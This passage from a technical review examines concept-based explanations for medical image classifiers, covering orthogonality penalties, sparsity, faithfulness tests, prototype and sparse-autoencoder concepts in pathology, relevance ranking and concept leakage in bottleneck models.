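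| Jia and colleagues | Vectors by constraint, maps by penalty | Birds and cars |
| Carretero and colleagues | Fixed axes and locations | Birds, cars, pets, flowers and other photographs |
| Lin and Wright | Attention heads | Birds and human faces |
| Hou and colleagues | Correlated activations | Skin images |

The two prototype networks with strict orthogonality and the one with separate attention heads were tested only on natural images. Hou and colleagues used an orthogonal rotation on medical images, but for labeled concepts. A fair test would be to train the same medical classifier with either a hard constraint or soft penalties of several strengths, then compare accuracy and the overlap between galleries. For now, the evidence on medical images is thin but favors a moderate penalty.

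### When the findings themselves are correlated

A bird's head and wing are separate parts, but medical findings often share features or occur together. Prostate cancer is an example, because both Gleason pattern 3 and pattern 4 involve glands. Suppose an embedding has one number for glands in general, one for separate glands and one for fused glands:

pattern 3 = (1, 1, 0)

pattern 4 = (1, 0, 1)

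Accurate vectors for the two patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Making the second vector orthogonal to the first changes it from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1). Because of the −0.5, separate glands now lower the activation for pattern 4, so the vector represents something like "fused glands and no separate ones" instead of "fused glands", although both patterns can occur in the same patch.

Negative numbers are unavoidable in such cases. Carretero and colleagues prove that two orthogonal vectors without negative entries cannot both be nonzero in the same position, so at least one of them would need a zero in the position for glands.

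Whitening has a similar effect on activations. Suppose two signs of melanoma each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 across the training images. Whitening replaces the first with

1.49 × first sign − 0.75 × second sign

and the second with the mirror image of this. An image that is one standard deviation above average for the first sign and average for the second gets 1.49 for the first. An image that is one standard deviation above average for both gets 0.75, although it shows the first sign just as clearly. The new number measures the sign relative to what the other sign would lead one to expect. A dermatologist who read it as the amount of the first sign would underestimate that sign in the typical melanoma, which shows both.

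Hou and colleagues propose softening the orthogonality requirement in future work, because concepts are correlated. A soft penalty already allows this, since two vectors can stay 60 degrees apart if the better fit to the data outweighs the penalty. A hard constraint is less risky when the encoder is trained under it, because the encoder can rearrange the embeddings to satisfy it. With a fixed encoder, only the vectors can move, and patches of pattern 4 would still activate the vector for pattern 3.

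A strict constraint may also split a real theme. Surplus prototypes can no longer be duplicates, so they may come to represent minor variants of the theme.

### Does sparsity separate themes or split them?

Jia and colleagues switch off surplus prototypes by giving each prototype a nonnegative weight that can fall to zero during training. Each training step subtracts a small constant from every weight and sets any negative result to zero, so a prototype stays active only if it lowers the classification loss enough to offset the subtraction. They start with ten prototypes per class, and after training most bird images activate three and most car images four. The constant must be large enough to remove redundant prototypes but small enough to keep useful ones.

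This kind of sparsity removes prototypes but does not by itself separate the remaining ones. The same is true of the third training stage in ADAPT, the prostate grading model, where Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted only a few prototypes to contribute to each decision. If the model had two copies of a good pattern 4 prototype, it might keep both, because both would be specific to pattern 4.

In a sparse autoencoder, the sparsity penalty can favor similar vectors over orthogonal ones. Suppose small glands have the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and large glands have (0.6, 0.8). The orthogonal dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct both exactly, but each patch then needs activations of 0.8 and 0.6, totaling 1.4. If the dictionary instead has one vector for each gland size, each patch needs only a single activation of 1, so the penalty is lower. Yet these two vectors have a cosine similarity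 of 0.96, and one would be a duplicate under Yeh and colleagues' rule.

Separate vectors for glands of different sizes are useful if gland size affects the grade. If it does not, they split one theme, and the reader has to interpret two galleries of glands with no obvious reason for the difference. Sparsity limits how many vectors are active on a patch, regardless of which distinctions matter in medicine.

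### Distinct vectors with the same meaning

In PathoSpatial, Liu and colleagues compared the 12 tissue prototypes with pathologists' annotations of one patient's sample. Three prototypes matched connective tissue with few immune cells, and two matched tumor. Although the penalty had discouraged similar vectors, a reader would still give several prototypes the same name. For display, Liu and colleagues merged some tissue prototypes that were adjacent on the slide, and merged similar gene-activity prototypes.

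There are two likely reasons. First, an encoder may represent differences in staining or texture that a pathologist does not notice or considers irrelevant, and these differences are enough to separate the vectors. Second, the penalty acts only on the prototypes, not on the patches they select. Each prototype uses up to 60 of its best-matching patches per slide, and several prototypes may select the same patch.

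Vectors that seem to share a meaning may still have different effects, which a shared label would hide. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Two of the four were negative. One matched direct criticism, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and the other matched milder phrases, with words such as "not" and "doesn't". Adding phrases from the first concept to all test reviews lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding phrases from the second lowered it only to 0.364.

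In a study by Jia and colleagues, 50 people rated the orthogonal prototypes as more diverse than those of ProtoPNet and TesNet. Such ratings show that people see different regions, but not that they can tell what distinguishes one prototype from another. A more direct test would be to mix the exemplars of two concept vectors and ask pathologists to sort them into two groups. If the pathologists cannot do better than chance, the two vectors have the same meaning for them, whatever the angle between the vectors.

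## Whether the displayed concepts account for the decision

A gallery shows which patches activate a concept vector most, but the classifier may ignore that vector or use it mainly on other patches. In classifiers that add up weighted concepts, a formula shows how this can happen. For one class and a slide with N patches,

contribution of concept i = wᵢ × (a₁h₁ᵢ + a₂h₂ᵢ + … + a_N h_Nᵢ)

Here h₁ᵢ is the activation of concept i on patch 1, a₁ is that patch's attention weight, and wᵢ is the concept's weight for the class. The gallery depends only on the activations, so it can be clear even if wᵢ is zero and the concept contributes nothing to the class score.

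The exemplars can also be patches that contribute little. Suppose wᵢ is 2. A patch in the gallery with an activation of 5 and an attention weight of 0.001 contributes 0.01. A less typical patch with an activation of 1.5 and an attention weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6, which is 60 times as much, but the gallery doesn't show it. Many weak activations can also add up. In the earlier example, connective tissue supplied 63% of the total activation but was missing from the gallery.

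### Deletion, insertion and prediction from concepts alone

Researchers test faithfulness by changing what the classifier receives. In a deletion test, they remove a set of patches or set a concept's activation to zero, then measure how much the prediction changes. In an insertion test, they start from an empty input and add only the patches or concepts they are testing. If the original prediction returns, those patches or concepts were sufficient for it. Researchers can also keep all the concepts, discard everything else about the image, and measure how accurate the predictions remain, as Yeh and colleagues do with their completeness score.

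Deletion and insertion tests can seem to give conflicting results. Suppose a classifier reports a tumor if it finds either large nuclei or dead tissue, and a slide shows both. Deleting only one sign doesn't change the prediction, which suggests that neither matters, but inserting either one restores the prediction. If the classifier instead requires both signs, deleting either one reverses the prediction, but inserting only one doesn't restore it.

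Both tests also create unusual inputs. A classifier trained on slides with thousands of patches may behave oddly when it receives only eight, whichever eight they are. Running the same test with random patches gives a baseline.

### Which patches support a prediction

Attention heatmaps lead readers to treat the patches with the highest weights as the evidence for a diagnosis. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, tested whether they are, using nine kinds of multiple instance classifier on nine datasets, four for classification and five for survival. They call a set of patches sufficient if the prediction barely changes when only that set is kept, and necessary if the prediction changes substantially when the set is removed. The table shows the average change in performance. Saliency ranks patches by how sensitive the prediction is to them.

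| Patches | Only these kept | These removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| Selected by GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

The patches with the highest attention were much better than random ones, but they were neither fully sufficient nor strictly necessary. One reason is that slides often contain the same evidence several times. On BRACS, a set of breast tissue slides, Li and Su searched for groups of eight patches that preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. In 73% of the slides, they found at least two such groups with no patches in common. Showing only one group would be accurate but incomplete, and deleting that group might change the prediction little.

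GCE-MIL trains a gate for each patch, a number between 0 and 1, together with the classifier. A penalty discourages the gates from letting through more than about 5% of the patches. The gates also learn to cover eight written descriptions, such as "gland formation" and "necrotic tumor cells". If the selected patches match a description with strengths r₁, r₂ and so on, its coverage is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

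Two patches with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give a coverage of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. To classify a new slide, GCE-MIL keeps the patches with gates above 0.5 and adds others to improve coverage. On BRACS, using about 5% of the patches, its selection gave an F1 score of 0.748, compared with 0.597 for the patches with the highest attention.

Most of the gain in necessity came from limiting the number of patches. On BRACS, that limit raised the performance loss after removal from 0.090 to 0.318, while the written descriptions later raised it from 0.377 to 0.403. GCE-MIL therefore works largely by training a classifier to depend on a few patches, and it does not show which patches the classifier depended on before retraining.

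### Removing artifact concepts from ProtoMIL

A patch can pass both tests without anyone knowing what in it mattered. Sun and colleagues, in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, applied deletion to concepts instead. Their ProtoMIL has four steps:

1. CONCH, a pathology encoder, turns each patch of 256 by 256 pixels into an embedding of 512 numbers.
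2. A sparse autoencoder with 2,048 concept vectors converts the embedding into activations. It learned from 3 million patches of lymph node tissue (Camelyon16) and 4.7 million of prostate tissue (PANDA). An average patch activates ten vectors, and only 74 were active on any of these patches.
3. For each active vector, the researchers show the ten patches with the highest activations from a probe set of 10,000 normal and 10,000 tumor patches. Pathologists look at these exemplars and name the concept.
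4. An attention module and a linear classifier learn to distinguish tumor from normal slides, using only the concept activations. The formula at the start of this section gives each concept's contribution.

A pathologist judged that 75% of the concepts found on Camelyon16 and 86% of those on PANDA showed a single pathology feature, such as "epithelial tumor cells with rosette formation". Five of the 74 concepts showed artifacts: blue ink, yellow ink, pen marks, black pigment and blur. On PANDA, three of the ten concepts that contributed most to the predictions had no diagnostic value: the blur concept and two that showed tissue borders.

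Sun and colleagues set the activations of the artifact and border concepts to zero and retrained the classifier. The table compares the results with those of three classifiers that use the image embeddings directly.

| Classifier | Camelyon16 accuracy | Camelyon16 AUROC | PANDA accuracy | PANDA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMIL, all concepts | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.970 |
| ProtoMIL after removal | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.964 |
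| Attention pooling | 0.922 | 0.908 | 0.892 | 0.953 |
| CLAM | 0.915 | 0.966 | 0.884 | 0.979 |
| TransMIL | 0.938 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.977 |

Removing the concepts made little difference to performance. The new classifier got two or three more of the roughly 130 Camelyon16 test slides right, and the AUROC fell slightly on both datasets. The removed concepts were therefore unnecessary for the task, although the original PANDA classifier had used some of them heavily. The pathologist found the concepts behind the new classifier's predictions more relevant to the diagnosis. A test on slides where blur or borders had a different relationship to cancer would show whether the classifier had become more reliable, but the researchers did not run one.

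The list of contributions is also incomplete because ProtoMIL's attention module uses the same activations. A concept can raise a patch's attention weight, and therefore other concepts' contributions on that patch, while its own contribution stays near zero. Setting the concept's activation to zero removes both its direct effect and its effect through attention, but ranking concepts by contribution shows only the direct effect.

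### When another concept carries the same signal

Removing one of two duplicate concepts can leave part of an unwanted theme in the prediction, as in the earlier example, and training the classifier again can restore the rest. Suppose one of the two border concepts has the activation s and the other 0.5s on every patch, and the classifier uses only the stronger one, with a weight of 1. An expert removes that concept, and the classifier trains again. If it now gives the other concept a weight of 2, it gets

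2 × 0.5s = s

The predictions do not change, and the classifier still relies on borders. The expert would have to recognize and remove both concepts, which is difficult if the second gallery looks different or if its concept did not contribute noticeably before the removal.

Several unrelated vectors can also carry the signal together. If blur lowers the activation of every concept that depends on sharp nuclei, a classifier can still infer blur from these low values after the blur concept is removed. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) add in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that an artifact may be entangled with valid features. In melanoma detection, for example, a network may represent suspicious colors together with natural variation in skin tone, so removing one can damage its representation of the other.

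*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found both problems in text classifiers. One removal method left some features of the unwanted concept in place. Another deleted the directions that revealed the concept, but it also deleted useful features. It deleted more of them as the concept became more strongly correlated with the task, until the classifier was only guessing.

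A simple way to check the removal is to train a new classifier to detect the artifact from the remaining activations. If it succeeds, the activations still contain information about the artifact, although the diagnostic classifier may not use it. One can find out by testing the diagnostic classifier on images where the artifact occurs with the opposite class, as Kim and colleagues did with tissue folds.

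### Ranking exemplars by relevance

Galleries can better reflect what contributed to the decision if researchers rank patches by relevance, which estimates how much a concept's activation contributed to a particular output. Researchers can calculate relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through the network from the output score. At each step, the method divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 4.5 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its value, the inputs receive 3 and 1.5.

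Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, compared channels' most activating images with their most relevant ones in a network that classifies everyday photographs. For several channels, the most activating images suggested that the channels detected white strokes. The most relevant images showed written characters, and the network was using these channels to detect a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The researchers then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another. The watermark had helped, but the network could still recognize the safe without it. One of the channels also helped the network recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it for all images could harm valid predictions.

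Relevance can also distinguish vectors with similar galleries. Four channels in another layer responded to buttons and keys. One for keyboard layouts counted toward the class "laptop computer", while two for round buttons counted against it. Merging these channels as duplicates would have hidden this difference.

Achtibat and colleagues also asked non-experts whether a black border had influenced a network's prediction. With relevance-ranked exemplars and a separate heatmap for each concept, they were right in 89.1% of cases where the border mattered and 72.6% of cases where it did not. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. None of the comparison methods showed exemplars ranked by activation, so the study does not isolate the effect of the ranking.

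Muench, Thielmann and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison for tissue in *Concept-based explanation of gene expression prediction from H&E images*. Their network predicts gene activity at different points in a colorectal tumor from an ordinary stained image. They combined relevance propagation with a sparse autoencoder and compared concepts derived from activations with concepts derived from relevances. They concluded that relevances link the tissue's appearance to the predictions more directly than activations do.

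The network classified tumors into two molecular subtypes fairly accurately, with a weighted F1 score of 0.872 for separate locations and 0.819 when the researchers combined them. In a second collection of tumors, the combined score was 0.770. These scores measure the network's predictions, so they are not evidence that relevance gives better explanations. The conclusion about relevance is also partly true by construction, because the method calculates relevance from the output. Since a relevance gallery is specific to one output, a vector used for several diagnoses may need a separate gallery for each.

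### Comparing explanations with known morphology

Researchers can also choose diseases whose appearance pathologists already know and check whether an explanation describes that appearance. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) built MorphoRecoveryBench for this purpose in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*. The benchmark has seven classification tasks from six organs, such as distinguishing two types of lung cancer. For 11 of the classes, they wrote reference descriptions from the medical literature, and a pathologist revised and approved them.

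The method they tested, SCOPE, starts with a list of 989 visual terms from the captions of educational pathology videos. A network that matches images with text gives each term a concept vector. SCOPE trains an ordinary attention-pooling classifier and rewrites each slide's pooled embedding as a sum of about 25 concept vectors. For a two-class task, the classifier's score then becomes

score = sum of the concept contributions + residual + constant

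The residual is the part of the score that the concepts do not reproduce. If the contributions are 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3, the residual is 0.5 and the constant is 0.1, the score is 2.4. A language model turns the average contributions for a class into a short description and, when given a second prompt, compares that description with the reference. The F1 score combines the share of claims that are correct with the share of reference features found. Across 47 explanations, the F1 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with a pathologist's scores.

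The table compares SCOPE with methods that assign concepts to each patch. CBM-SCOPE drops the residual, so it predicts from the concepts alone.

| Method | F1 of the explanation | AUROC of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 0.09 | – |
| Similarity to all 989 concepts, per patch | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 25 highest similarities, per patch | 0.31 | – |
| Sparse sum of concepts, per patch | 0.47 | 0.90 |
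| SCOPE | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| CBM-SCOPE | – | 0.93 |

CBM-SCOPE's AUROC shows that the concepts retain most of the information the classifier uses. AUROC fell more on some tasks, such as identifying a molecular subtype of breast cancer, where it went from 0.92 to 0.86. Dropping the residual also shifts the scores, so CBM-SCOPE needs a new decision threshold.

An F1 score of 0.50 means the descriptions contain many errors and omissions. For HPV-positive head and neck tumors, which are outside the benchmark, SCOPE described many lymphocytes and, in line with CLEAR-HPV's results, basaloid cells. But it also compared the pattern to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The result is unlikely to come entirely from the language model recognizing a disease from a few terms and filling in the rest from textbooks. A separate score, which rates the ranked concepts before the model writes anything, was 0.62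 for SCOPE and 0.07 for random concepts.

MorphoRecoveryBench measures whether an explanation is medically correct, not whether it faithfully describes the classifier's calculation. If a classifier relied on a scanner artifact, an accurate explanation would mention the artifact and get a low score, as with the letters "R" and "L" in Wienholt and colleagues' example. The classifier in the second row of the table may be a milder case. It adds up its concept contributions exactly, so they correctly describe its calculation, yet the resulting description was no better than one from random concepts. Lazard and colleagues suggest that each patch is similar to many correlated concepts, so the classifier can use the wrong ones and still predict well.

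### Models that decide through their concepts

Explanations added after training can miss what a classifier uses, so some researchers prefer models that can reach a diagnosis only through concept scores computed from the image. Sun, Tessier and colleagues use Concept MIL to make this case for whole-slide images. Users of such models can see how much each score counted and change any they consider wrong.

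Basing predictions on concepts may reduce accuracy somewhat. The Digital Pathology Association's *Towards Transparent AI in Computational Pathology*, a conference abstract, describes A-CEM, a model trained on 4,568 slides. It predicts tumor stage, the organ where the cancer started and the patient's age, then uses these concepts to predict survival. Its F1 score for survival was 74%, compared with 80% for a model without concepts.

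The main objection is concept leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for, as the keratinization score did in one version of PA-MIL. Leakage can occur even when the model detects the named feature correctly. Suppose keratin is present in 100 slides, half from HPV-positive tumors and half from HPV-negative ones. A correct yes-or-no label for keratin would be the same for all 100 slides, so it could not separate the two groups. But if the model scores HPV-negative slides around 0.95 and HPV-positive ones around 0.85, a classifier can separate them with a threshold of 0.9.

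*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the diagnosis, c is the yes-or-no concept, ĉ is the model's score, and H is the remaining uncertainty. In the keratin example, knowing that keratin is present leaves one bit of uncertainty about HPV, the same as a coin toss. Knowing the score as well leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

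*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, in which a concept's score carries extra information about the diagnosis, from inter-concept leakage, in which it carries extra information about another concept. For example, a keratin score might also reflect the number of immune cells. If a doctor corrected the immune-cell score, the old value would still influence the diagnosis through the keratin score. A-CEM replaced separate yes-or-no concepts with sets of mutually exclusive categories, which reduced inter-concept leakage by 20%.

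*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model, so that the labels no longer carry information about the image or its class. A model that used only the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. The paper found strong leakage in LF-CBM, which doesn't use concept labels, because its final layer could predict the class from small differences in the activations.

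A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four concept models and found task leakage of 0.052, 0.098 and 0.108 in three of them, but only 0.002 in the fourth, ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Leakage tests therefore need to accompany deletion tests, which would show that changing the concepts has little effect on the predicted label.

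Rounding every score to yes or no prevents the kind of leakage in the keratin example, but it also discards useful differences in degree, such as whether a growth pattern covers 2% or 60% of a slide. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that restricting a model to its concepts can also lower accuracy substantially if the concepts omit something important.

Prototypes and dictionary vectors have no true labels to compare with their activations, but a similar problem can arise. Suppose a gland vector has an average activation of 3.0 on glands from one hospital and 3.4 on glands from another because the hospitals stain tissue differently. Every exemplar shows glands, and the pathologist names the concept correctly, but if cancer is more common at one hospital, the classifier can use the 0.4 difference to help predict the diagnosis. Researchers could look for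 this by comparing activations across hospitals on patches that pathologists consider equally clear examples of glands.
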